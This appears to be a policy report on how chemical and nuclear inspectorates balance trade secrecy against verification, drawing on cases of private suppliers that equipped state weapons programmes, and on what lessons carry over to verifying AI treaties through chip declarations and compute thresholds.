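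A company can also protect secrets unrelated to the inspection by removing papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers and limiting how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. Or it can use random selective access, which lets inspectors choose only some of the buildings or filing cabinets to search. If one of ten cabinets held evidence of a breach and inspectors could open three, they would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it. The UK government advises companies to use these methods sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions.

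Government escorts keep the inspectors within their mandate and advise the company on what it may cover. A government can also reject an individual inspector in advance, which could help if a company feared that the inspector had ties to a competitor.

A full chemical analysis of a sample could reveal an unpatented product, so the OPCW can set its software to report only matches with its library of relevant chemicals.

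OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Five years may be too short for a company that uses the same process for decades. IAEA employees have a similar duty with no end date.

In Britain, unauthorized disclosure of information obtained under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* is a crime, with a few exceptions. If an OPCW employee leaks confidential information, the Director-General must investigate and can discipline the person. In a serious case, the Director-General can also waive the employee's immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission hears disputes over confidentiality between the OPCW and a member state.

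A company whose secrets leak has little remedy. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a manufacturer whose recipe reached a competitor could not recover its losses from the organization and would have to rely on its own government or on national law.

### Who decides what inspectors may not see

The Convention sets out managed access in most detail for challenge inspections, but companies use many of the same methods during routine inspections. The IAEA's main rule on managed access is Article 7 of the Additional Protocol. The table compares the two.

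| | Challenge inspection under the Convention | Article 7 of the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state may protect | Sensitive sites, and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons | Commercial secrets, information that could help someone build nuclear weapons, and safety or physical security |
| Who decides | The inspectors and the state negotiate access, and the state chooses what to cover | The state asks for managed access, and then makes arrangements with the IAEA |
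| What the state must do in return | Make every reasonable effort to show that anything hidden has nothing to do with the suspected breach | Let the IAEA do what it needs to do to give credible assurance that nothing is undeclared |
| Examples | Lifting part of a cover, or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway | Covering a display while inspectors take swabs and measure radiation nearby |

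Under either treaty, a company can ask for its trade secrets to be protected, but it does not have the final say. Its government deals with the inspectors and is responsible for the result.

Article 7's wording is stricter because it depends on what the IAEA needs to establish, whereas under the Convention a state could make a reasonable effort and still leave the inspectors unsure. In practice the difference may be smaller, because IAEA inspectors can't remove a cover themselves either. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) says that the IAEA typically responds to excessive concealment by clarifying the limits and then announcing another visit. The IAEA can also take the matter to its Board.

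In their guide for the US Department of Energy, Durst and colleagues tell operators that they must identify in advance the places where they want managed access. Article 7 allows states to do this but does not require it. Doing so is still sensible, because some visits come with only two hours' notice.

The IAEA also has a general duty of secrecy. The preamble to Britain's protocol, published by the UK government (2024), restates that the agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets.

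### Inspecting a centrifuge hall without seeing inside the centrifuges

Trade secrets are especially hard to protect at enrichment plants. A centrifuge design is valuable to competitors and to any government that wants to make material for a bomb. Governments therefore have their own reasons to keep the design secret, whoever owns the plant.

A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so operators pipe many of them together into groups called cascades. An operator could make highly enriched uranium by connecting cascades one after another or by feeding enriched gas back through the machines, and inspectors can't rule this out by measuring cylinders outside the cascade hall.

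A former IAEA official recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that inspectors were refused when they first asked to enter the hall at Almelo, in the Netherlands. Urenco ran the plant, but governments prolonged the dispute. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses British, German and American government documents to show that disagreements held up a standard approach for more than a decade.

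In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom. The first three jointly controlled Urenco's technology but struggled to agree with one another. By late 1981, according to Walker, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government would make its own deal with the inspectors over Almelo.

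The project concluded on 4 February 1983, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*. It recommended limited-frequency unannounced access to the cascade halls. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, describes this as the best solution the participants found for protecting sensitive information while keeping inspections credible.

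The visits are unannounced so that an operator can't reconnect the pipes before inspectors arrive, and limited in number so that inspectors see less of the technology. Durst and colleagues report that by 2009 inspectors typically visited a plant this way 4 to 14 times a year and asked to enter the hall within two hours of giving notice.

Inside the plant, inspectors compare the pipes with reference photographs and look for extra equipment that could add or remove gas. They can measure radiation through the main pipes to detect highly enriched uranium, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of it. The photographs stay at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities.

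This lets inspectors check whether the hall is making highly enriched uranium without learning how a centrifuge works. Each machine's casing hides its rotor, the fast-spinning tube that separates the uranium. Inspectors don't need to know what the rotor is made of or how its bearings work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a similar idea for AI chips. An auditor would learn whether a chip was in use but nothing about its computation, so a company would not have to reveal its model weights.

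Inspections of centrifuge plants still have gaps. Operators and governments generally do not allow permanent cameras in the halls and seldom let inspectors take gas samples there. Some countries do not allow unannounced visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, so operators can predict when inspectors will not come. Swabs might still find traces later, but this predictability would help an operator who wanted to cheat.

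Applying the new approach also took time. Tempus reports in *Progress in safeguards* that the IAEA began negotiating it with certain states in 1983. Enrichment plants were then the only type of facility where the agency had not fully met its inspection goals at any site, because it was still working out how to cover some ways of diverting uranium.

### Sharing plant data at Georges Besse II

Even ordinary accounting data can reveal how much enrichment work a plant's centrifuges do. Suppose a hall of 1,000 centrifuges turns 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium into 100 kilograms enriched to 4.5 per cent every week. That takes about 635 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort, so each machine produces about 33 units a year. Competitors would like to know that figure, and so would a government planning its own enrichment plant.

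At the Georges Besse II plant in France, the inspectorates and the mainly state-owned company Orano agreed on a compromise for monitoring the scales under Orano's cylinders. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes how Orano shares readings from the scales every ten minutes. Inspectors do not connect directly to the scales, because a continuous signal could reveal commercial information and details of how the centrifuges perform. Orano was also concerned about cyberattacks, so the system has safeguards to stop malicious code from reaching the plant's controls.

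The readings go straight into the inspectors' custody. Software then checks whether the amount of uranium entering the process matches the amount leaving it. If someone connected an undeclared cylinder, the amounts would no longer match. The readings come through the operator's own equipment, so inspectors still make unannounced visits to confirm that they are genuine.

The IAEA cut its inspection days at the plant by 60 per cent. Euratom did not reduce its own effort, partly because its inspectors maintain the system. Vial and colleagues judged that the inspectorates now had tighter control with less work overall. These researchers worked for the inspectorates and the French authorities, and the approach had been in use for less than a year, so the results are promising but not independent proof. Still, the results show that an operator can share much more data without showing inspectors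 the inside of a centrifuge.

### Brazil's screens at Resende

The best-known dispute over concealing centrifuges from inspectors involved a state-owned company, Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil, which runs the enrichment plant at Resende with centrifuges that the Brazilian navy developed. In 2004, before the plant opened, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges and would not let IAEA inspectors look behind them.

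Brazil said it was protecting its own technology, including the use of magnets to reduce friction on the rotor. Some foreign experts suspected that the panels hid a design copied from elsewhere. Even from the outside, a centrifuge's height gives a good idea of the rotor's length, and longer rotors can usually enrich more uranium.

The panels also hid some of the connections between the centrifuges. Inspectors needed to see those connections to rule out a secret supply of uranium or a different arrangement of cascades. Under a compromise reached in late 2004, inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges and check the uranium going in and out, but the centrifuges stayed covered. The plant opened in 2006.

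Inspectors at Resende therefore see less than those at Urenco's plants, who can walk among the casings. The Resende inspectors can still check the connections, which matter most for detecting misuse. Brazil has no Additional Protocol, so the two sides could not use the protocol's Article 7 to settle the dispute.

State ownership did not make Brazil more willing to show its technology to inspectors. This is good evidence that nationalization would not remove the conflict between secrecy and inspection, though one case can't prove that state companies are generally more secretive. A government may guard a national technology more closely than a company would, because it worries about more than lost sales.

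### Leaks, break-ins and cyberattacks

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an OPCW or IAEA inspector giving a company's trade secrets to a competitor, which is somewhat reassuring after thousands of inspections. But a company might never discover a leak, and if it did, both the company and the inspectorate would have reasons to keep quiet.

Inspectors have leaked other information. After the 2018 attack on Douma in Syria, internal OPCW documents about the investigation became public. In February 2020 the OPCW announced that an inquiry had found two former officials in breach of their confidentiality duties. The documents concerned a political dispute over who had carried out the attack, so the case offers little evidence about commercial secrets, but it shows that secrecy agreements can fail when employees strongly disagree with their organization.

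Confidential IAEA reports on Iran also regularly reach journalists, usually after the agency has sent them to its member states. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi said that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents some years earlier. Governments, including those under inspection, can therefore threaten an inspectorate's secrets.

Foreign intelligence services have targeted the OPCW. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a hire car beside its headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into wireless networks. The Netherlands expelled the officers and made the case public that October. Russia denied that they had been carrying out an attack.

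The OPCW was then working on the Salisbury poisoning and the Douma attack, which probably interested Russia more than any company's trade secrets. But an intruder in its systems could also have found commercial information. Keeping papers at the plant gives a company some protection, because hackers who break into the OPCW can't steal documents it never received.

The attacks have continued. In March 2026, the OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council that staff had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the Council's previous session in October 2025, and had also stopped one advanced malware campaign. He warned that a successful campaign of this kind could give attackers full control of the OPCW's systems or expose confidential information.

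A violent group also broke into the OPCW's headquarters building in December 2021, and the OPCW has since improved its doors and access controls. Another €6 million of work on gates, fences and alarms should begin at the end of 2026. Such weaknesses would matter more at an AI inspectorate that held copies of model weights, because a thief could use the weights straight away.

### Why drug companies fought biological inspections

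American drug companies had stronger reasons than most chemical companies to fear inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. A drug made with living cells often depends on one carefully developed strain, and someone who took a live sample could grow more of it. Nobody could do this with a sample from a chemical plant, though it may still reveal a product.

The industry's main trade group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed routine visits but was more willing to accept investigations of specific accusations. Under President Clinton, American negotiators also pressed for limits on routine visits. The 2001 draft treaty gave the host country wide control over what visitors could see.

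President George W. Bush's administration still rejected the draft that July. It argued that the inspections would put business secrets at risk and would be too weak to catch cheats. It also wanted to protect secret American research on defences against biological weapons, and feared that the treaty would undermine export controls.

Concerns about commercial secrecy probably weakened the draft more than they contributed to its defeat. If the drug companies had dropped their objections, the administration would still have had three other objections. Two of those concerned the government's own research and its trade policy, so they didn't depend on drug companies being privately owned.

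The draft also faced a serious technical objection. Inspectors can't account for a microbe by weight as they can for plutonium, because someone could remove a tiny amount and grow more elsewhere. Much of the equipment for making vaccines can also be used to grow dangerous organisms. Supporters of the draft replied that visits could still make cheating harder and give governments a way to resolve suspicions.

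European governments' support for the treaty is further evidence that secrecy was not decisive. Britain and Germany both supported finishing it, even though they had large drug industries with secrets of their own, and their companies also wanted limits on visits.

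## Private suppliers that equipped state weapons programmes

Governments spent more than a decade working out how inspectors could enter a centrifuge hall without learning how the machines worked, but some of the people who had helped to build the machines were willing to sell the designs. In August 1988 Bruno Stemmler, a chemist who had worked for the German company MAN New Technology, which had made centrifuges for Urenco, flew to Baghdad with a thick stack of classified centrifuge drawings, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. The drawings went to Iraq's secret enrichment programme.

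IAEA inspectors at Urenco's plants could not have noticed, because no uranium was missing. Chemical weapons inspections have the same gap. A company can sell equipment, ingredients or expertise to a weapons programme abroad while its plant complies with every rule. A firm that makes machine tools or arranges deals may have no site to declare.

The public record of this trade is patchy. UNMOVIC, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003, knew a great deal about the suppliers but deliberately left the names of countries, companies and individuals out of its published history. Most public information about particular firms therefore comes from trials, official inquiries and independent researchers.

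### Iraq's chemical suppliers

UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) counts more than 200 foreign suppliers that provided major technology, equipment or materials for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. They included government agencies as well as private companies and brokers. About 95 per cent of the ingredients for Iraq's chemical weapons came from abroad. Foreign contractors designed most of the plants that made the weapons agents, though not as dedicated weapons plants.

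Only some suppliers knew what the goods were for. According to UNMOVIC (2006), Iraq's programme used a state pesticide enterprise as cover, which gave foreign contractors a believable reason for its orders.

In 1984, after a UN mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war, several countries began to license exports of certain chemicals. West Germany also began to license exports of whole chemical plants, mainly to stop the company Karl Kolb from shipping equipment to Iraq's chemical complex at Samarra. Karl Kolb challenged the block on its shipments in court and won, according to a White House report reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq Special Weapons* (1991).

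Three years later a German campaign group, the Society for Threatened Peoples, publicly accused Karl Kolb and more than 40 other firms of sharing responsibility for Iraq's gas attacks. A court in Bonn ordered the group not to repeat the accusations and threatened it with heavy fines. In March 1991, after the Gulf War, prosecutors indicted 12 people and one corporation over exports to Samarra.

American and British officials also allowed exports of sensitive goods. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* analyses a list of export licences that the US Commerce Department released in 1991. It concludes that the department approved licences for millions of dollars' worth of equipment that it knew would end up in Iraqi missile and other military programmes. The Wisconsin Project campaigns for tighter controls, but it worked from the government's own list.

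In Britain, prosecutors charged three directors of Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool company under Iraqi control, with misleading the licensing authorities. The trial collapsed in November 1992, when a former minister admitted that the government had known the machines could have military uses. An official inquiry led by a judge, Sir Richard Scott, reported in 1996 that ministers had relaxed the export guidelines without properly telling Parliament.

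The most successful prosecution was that of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader. He bought thiodiglycol, the ink ingredient that can also be made into mustard gas, in the United States and Japan, and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. Between 1985 and early 1988 he delivered more than 1,100 tonnes in 20 shipments, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). After 1984 he was Iraq's only supplier of the chemical. Because he was a dealer, an inspectorate that visited only chemical plants would have had little reason to visit him.

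Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States, but after his release he went to Iraq and stayed until the 2003 invasion. In 2005 a Dutch court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove that he shared the Iraqi leaders' intent. It sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes, which an appeal court raised to 17, partly as a warning to other traders. The Dutch Supreme Court later took off six months because the proceedings had lasted so long, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

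A civil court also ordered van Anraat to pay 16 victims €25,000 each, according to *Dutch businessman Van Anraat sentenced to pay Euro 25.000,00 in damages* by Prakken d'Oliveira, the victims' law firm. The case shows that a court can hold a middleman responsible for what a foreign state does with his goods. But his conviction came 17 years after his last delivery, too late to affect the war.

### Iraq's centrifuge suppliers

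Stemmler reached Iraq through H+H Metalform, a small German company that made machines for shaping steel into thin, strong tubes. *German Companies, Deliveries to Areas of Tension* (Rietz, 2001) describes how Iraq gained control over the company. Iraq placed an order too large for H+H to finance. When German banks refused to lend the money, Iraq paid in advance and took a stake through a subsidiary of a state arms manufacturer. Iraq eventually owned half of H+H.

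H+H sold Iraq machines and put it in touch with former MAN employees, who brought designs far better than the old American one Iraqi engineers had been using. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, interviewed both the Iraqi engineers and the German suppliers. According to its website, exportcontrols.info, Iraq could probably have made enough highly enriched uranium for several weapons a year by the mid-1990s if the Gulf War had not happened.

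German officials began investigating in 1989, but much of the story emerged only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995 and Iraq revealed more about its nuclear programme. Iraqi officials then described the help they had received from Karl Heinz Schaab, another former MAN employee, who had supplied drawings of a more advanced centrifuge.

The penalties were light. A German court convicted senior H+H managers of illegal exports for Iraq's missile and conventional arms programmes, but prosecutors added no charges over the centrifuges. Schaab pleaded guilty to treason in 1999 and received a five-year sentence. The final part of *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* explains that he left the court free because the judges counted each month he had already spent in a Brazilian jail as three. Stemmler died before prosecutors could charge him.

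Rietz, who defended Schaab and one of H+H's owners, blames the licensing system as well as his clients. He says the German export office had too few staff with the right expertise, and that a former official made a good living advising companies on how to get applications approved. Rietz had an interest in spreading the blame, but exportcontrols.info also describes German controls in the late 1980s as weak.

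### Imhausen-Chemie and the plant at Rabta

Imhausen-Chemie was a private chemical company in south-west Germany. In 1984 its head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, signed a contract to build what Libya described as a pharmaceutical factory at Rabta, south of Tripoli. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the judges who tried him concluded that the plant was "clearly intended for the production of chemical warfare agents" and that he knew this before he signed.

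Imhausen pretended that the project was in Hong Kong to obtain engineering drawings from Salzgitter Industriebau, part of an industrial group that the West German state then owned. Many of Salzgitter's engineers seem to have believed the story. An inspector at Imhausen's own factory would probably have found a legitimate chemical business.

Leaks from American intelligence made the trade public at the start of 1989. Chancellor Helmut Kohl and his foreign minister first rejected the accusations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. Within weeks the government had to admit to parliament that its officials had received warnings years earlier, including one from the embassy in Moscow in 1985.

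Hippenstiel-Imhausen pleaded guilty in 1990 and went to prison for five years. Three of his staff later received sentences of 10 to 16 months. One of them admitted he had known by 1986 that the deliveries were illegal. He handed the court a cheque for 225,000 marks, the amount of his bonus, according to JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas*.

The prosecutions were fairly quick and included the head of the company, but Libya kept the plant. It made more than 20 tonnes of mustard gas before joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004. It then declared the plant and converted it to make medicines.

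### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering subcontractor to Urenco. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with knowledge of centrifuge designs and suppliers, and later led the state laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

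From 1987 Khan and his associates also sold centrifuge technology to other countries. Iran bought drawings and parts. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when Khan was exposed. Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant and also received drawings of a nuclear weapon.

Much of the work went to private businesses in other countries. A trading company in Dubai handled orders, and engineers from Germany, Switzerland and South Africa supplied equipment. A factory in Malaysia owned by Scomi, an oil and gas services company, made thousands of centrifuge parts. Scomi said it did not know what the parts were for, and Malaysian police cleared the company.

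Western governments had long suspected Khan. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Dutch authorities had twice chosen not to arrest Khan because the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted to keep watching him. The CIA and British intelligence later got informants inside the network. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its weapons programmes and handed over documents that exposed the suppliers.

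Waiting may have helped the agencies map the whole network, but it also gave Iran more than ten years to learn how to build centrifuges.

Prosecutors achieved little. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. In 2008, a German court sentenced one engineer to five and a half years in prison, most of which he had already served. In South Africa, two men received suspended sentences. Three members of a Swiss family who had helped the CIA pleaded guilty in 2012 and did not have to return to prison. The Swiss government had destroyed many of the files in their case, partly because they contained weapon designs.

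### Why the controls failed

The three cases had several different causes, and a remedy for one would not necessarily have helped with the others.

| Cause | Example | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Goods not yet controlled | Chemical equipment sold to Iraq before 1984 | Longer control lists |
| Poor licensing | German machine tools for Iraq | More and better-trained officials |
| Governments that ignored or set aside warnings | Matrix Churchill and Rabta | Scrutiny by parliaments, courts and the press |
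| Deliberate fraud | Imhausen's invented project in Hong Kong | Customs checks, intelligence and prosecution |

A dishonest buyer can also deceive an honest manufacturer. In 1990 a German dealer sent Iraq 250,000 magnetic cores that other German companies had made. An expert witness said the cores were enough for 10,000 centrifuge motors, according to acamedia.info's summary of the court case. Smugglers of AI chips have also bought through middlemen.

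Most of this trade is not evidence of how well the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Additional Protocol works. Iraq's purchases ended in 1990 and Imhausen's work at Rabta ended in the late 1980s, before either agreement existed. Khan's sales to Iran also began before then, but his sales to Libya continued until 2003. By that time states could adopt an additional protocol, but Iran, Libya, North Korea and Malaysia did not have one in force.

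South Africa is the closest to an exception. Its protocol took effect in September 2002, while an engineering company near Johannesburg was building pipework for Libya's enrichment plant. But the protocol's list of manufacturing activities includes making centrifuge rotor tubes and assembling whole centrifuges, and leaves out this kind of pipework. The IAEA would have learned of the company only through an export report, and police seized the equipment before it left the country.

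The older comprehensive safeguards agreements have a worse record. Iran and Libya both had one, and both hid nuclear material and enrichment work they should have declared. Inspectors were slow to find out, much as they had been in Iraq, and their failure there led governments to reform safeguards.

### Export controls and their limits

The Australia Group began in 1985 as an informal arrangement among governments that wanted to match their licensing rules for chemical exports. It later added biological materials and equipment. Its members agree on common lists of items to control, and each government then licenses its own companies' exports.

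According to UNMOVIC, Iraq acknowledged that export controls had seriously affected its weapons programmes by the late 1980s. It ran short of chemical ingredients and equipment, and failed to buy fermenters for a dedicated biological weapons plant. But it turned to companies in countries with weaker rules, and in one case obtained several hundred tonnes of an important ingredient with a certificate that falsely stated who would use it.

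Governments founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test. The group originally concentrated on equipment made specially for nuclear use. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, it added a list of dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses, including the type of machine H+H sold.

These groups cannot bind countries outside them. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group when Khan's associates worked there, and Malaysia did not pass a general law on strategic exports until 2010. China and Russia are still outside the Australia Group.

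Requiring consensus can also delay changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the group's lists. Controls on AI hardware would have the same problem if one exporting country could veto each revision while chips improved every year.

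Knowledge is even harder to control, because an engineer can explain a design from memory, leaving customs officers nothing to inspect. West Germany responded in 1990 with a law that punished its citizens for helping to produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, even abroad. The maximum sentence was 15 years. Such a law may deter people like Stemmler, but enforcing it still depends on someone finding out what they have done.

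Export reports under the Additional Protocol can help inspectors find undeclared buyers. If Germany reported selling centrifuge housings to a country that had declared no enrichment, the agency could ask questions. But the reports cover only equipment and materials made specially for nuclear use, so a machine tool from H+H would not appear. States can volunteer information about dual-use exports and suspicious enquiries, though the protocol does not require it.

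### Matching import and export declarations

The Convention goes further for chemicals, because the OPCW can compare the exporting state's declaration with the importing state's. If one country reports exporting 200 tonnes of thiodiglycol to another, and the other reports importing none, the OPCW can ask both governments where the chemical went.

The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy can arise because only one government declares the trade, or because the two governments' figures differ by more than the declaration threshold. The totals have hardly changed in recent years.

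| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers between member states | 1,603 | 1,613 |
| Transfers above the threshold | 817 | 807 |
| Of these, transfers with a discrepancy | 581 (71%) | 567 (70%) |
| States Parties involved in discrepancies | 92 | 89 |

The declarations give national totals for each chemical and trading partner, so the OPCW cannot tell from them which company sold what. The OPCW also might not learn about a January shipment for almost 15 months, and by then a weapons programme could have used the chemical.

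Better customs data would probably remove many of the errors. Officials from 128 states discussed this at a meeting in November 2024, according to the OPCW (2025). For an AI treaty, a register that recorded each advanced chip by serial number could avoid some of these problems, because officials would not have to compare totals that customs offices had rounded or classified differently.

Trade with countries outside the Convention relies on a weaker check. A member exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member must obtain a certificate that the buyer will use them only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on. According to the OPCW, seven members declared such exports to three non-members for 2023. Iraq got around controls in the 1980s with similar certificates that were false.

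### Resolution 1540

In response to the Khan affair, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It requires all states to outlaw the making, acquisition and transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups and individuals. States must also control exports, brokering, transit and the financing of such trade. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for the resolution.

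The resolution closed a legal gap by binding countries that never joined the export control groups or the Convention. It also covers middlemen who arrange a sale without handling the goods. But it leaves each government to decide what counts as an "appropriate" and "effective" law. A Council committee reviews national reports and helps arrange assistance, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish a state that does little.

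Many governments need practical help more than another legal duty. OPCW staff have taught at workshops on the resolution in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, explaining which of the resolution's duties overlap with the Convention's. The 27 members that have not reported to the OPCW any of the basic laws the Convention requires have probably not done everything the resolution requires either.

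Resolution 1540 also does less to restrict governments themselves. It defines a "non-state actor" as one not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so a sale by a government laboratory on official orders would mostly fall under treaties instead. This matters in Khan's case because nobody outside Pakistan knows for certain how much its leaders approved.

### Would state ownership have stopped the trade?

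Money was the motive for most of the private suppliers. H+H depended on Iraqi orders, and Schaab's company was in financial trouble when he sold his drawings. A supporter of nationalization could argue that a state factory with a secure budget would have had less reason to risk such sales. A government that owned the only factory would also have had fewer sellers to watch.

However, state bodies took part in all three cases. In Iraq, the oil refining organization handled contracts for the chemical weapons programme, and the ministries of agriculture and health bought laboratory equipment for the biological weapons programme. UNMOVIC found that some of the foreign suppliers were government agencies. The West German state owned Salzgitter, which drew up plans for Rabta. The Iraqi government owned part of H+H, and its stake made the problem worse.

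Khan himself ran a state laboratory, and state ownership did not prevent the sales. Pakistan's government said he had acted on his own, which would mean that he ran an international business for more than 15 years without the government stopping him. Khan claimed in 2008 that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea, which would make the state one of the sellers. The government denied this.

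Iraq's government owned its entire weapons programme but still relied on private suppliers abroad. A country that nationalized its AI developers would likewise have to buy chips, and other governments would still need to know who was selling them.

Private suppliers could also be useful to inspectors, because they kept records that Iraq could not alter. Detailed information from former suppliers helped UN inspectors identify dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared. One supplier told them how much bacterial growth medium it had sold. Inspectors used the figures to press Iraq, which admitted in 1995 that it had worked on biological weapons. Some governments refused to let inspectors see what their companies had sold, and others shared their most sensitive information only once satisfied that inspectors could keep it secret.

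## What could be declared and inspected at AI companies

An inspectorate for AI would depend on private suppliers' records even more than the UN inspectors in Iraq did. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain.

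Most plans for verifying an AI agreement therefore begin with the chips. Inspectors would locate the chips and then check how companies use them. The second step is harder because the same chip can train a new model or run an existing one, which is called inference.

### Five designs and their assumptions about the state

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how states have verified three types of nuclear agreement. The strongest widely used verification system for each type has had no known major failure, though weaker early versions missed serious violations. Baker suggests verifying limits on large training runs with mechanisms built into the chips, and sending inspectors to check for tampering. The limits would apply to both governments and companies.

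*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. A government can, on its own, study satellite images, power use, customs records and payments, and encourage whistleblowers. It needs another state's permission to inspect that state's data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Chip location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use also need chip manufacturers' cooperation.

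Belfield's plan is the closest to the chemical and nuclear systems. Developers would remain private companies, but might need government approval for their largest training runs. National auditors would check data centres, and an international agency would check the national systems. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Later, the United States, its allies and the companies would train frontier models together in a public-private project.

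The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has produced two designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments are heavily involved in AI projects and that a well-funded state is trying to cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs and some AI research.

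| Design | Role of the state | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Accepts rules that bind both its agencies and its companies | Checking chips securely and cheaply without exposing private data |
| Wasil and colleagues | Grants or refuses access to sites | Inspectors probably cannot detect a forbidden run unless chips keep activity logs |
| Belfield | Regulates private developers, and later joins a shared project | The plan loses much of its force if progress stops depending on ever more compute |
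| Scher and Thiergart | Takes a major part in AI development | Telling training from other work when a state is trying to hide it |
| Scher and colleagues | Controls where chips are, how companies use them and what researchers study | Stopping better algorithms from making small training runs dangerous |

Scher and Thiergart's assumption about the state makes their problem harder, because a government has more ways to cheat than a company. They say many of the same tools would work for regulating companies at home.

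### What a company would declare

Suppose a private developer has a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Under a treaty modelled on the chemical and nuclear systems, the company would tell its government where the building is, how much electricity it can draw, how the chips connect, and each chip's serial number. It would also declare any large training run in advance. The government would pass these declarations to the inspectorate.

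American export rules already require part of this. Foreign data centres that receive advanced chips under an approval called Data Center Validated End User must keep an inventory and report on it twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The general record-keeping rules do not require other buyers to keep such an inventory.

A treaty would also have to define a large training run. Most proposals measure size by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, used in training. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make training illegal above a set limit. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, so the choice of limit depends partly on how cautious the proposers want to be.

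Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit. They would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal. Their agreement would also forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility.

The 16-chip rule works much better for the upper limit, 10^24 FLOP, than for the lower one, 10^22 FLOP. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated maximum for ordinary training, 16 of them would take almost five years to reach the upper limit and 18 days to reach the lower one. A small company could therefore carry out training that required approval without having enough chips to require monitoring.

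### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

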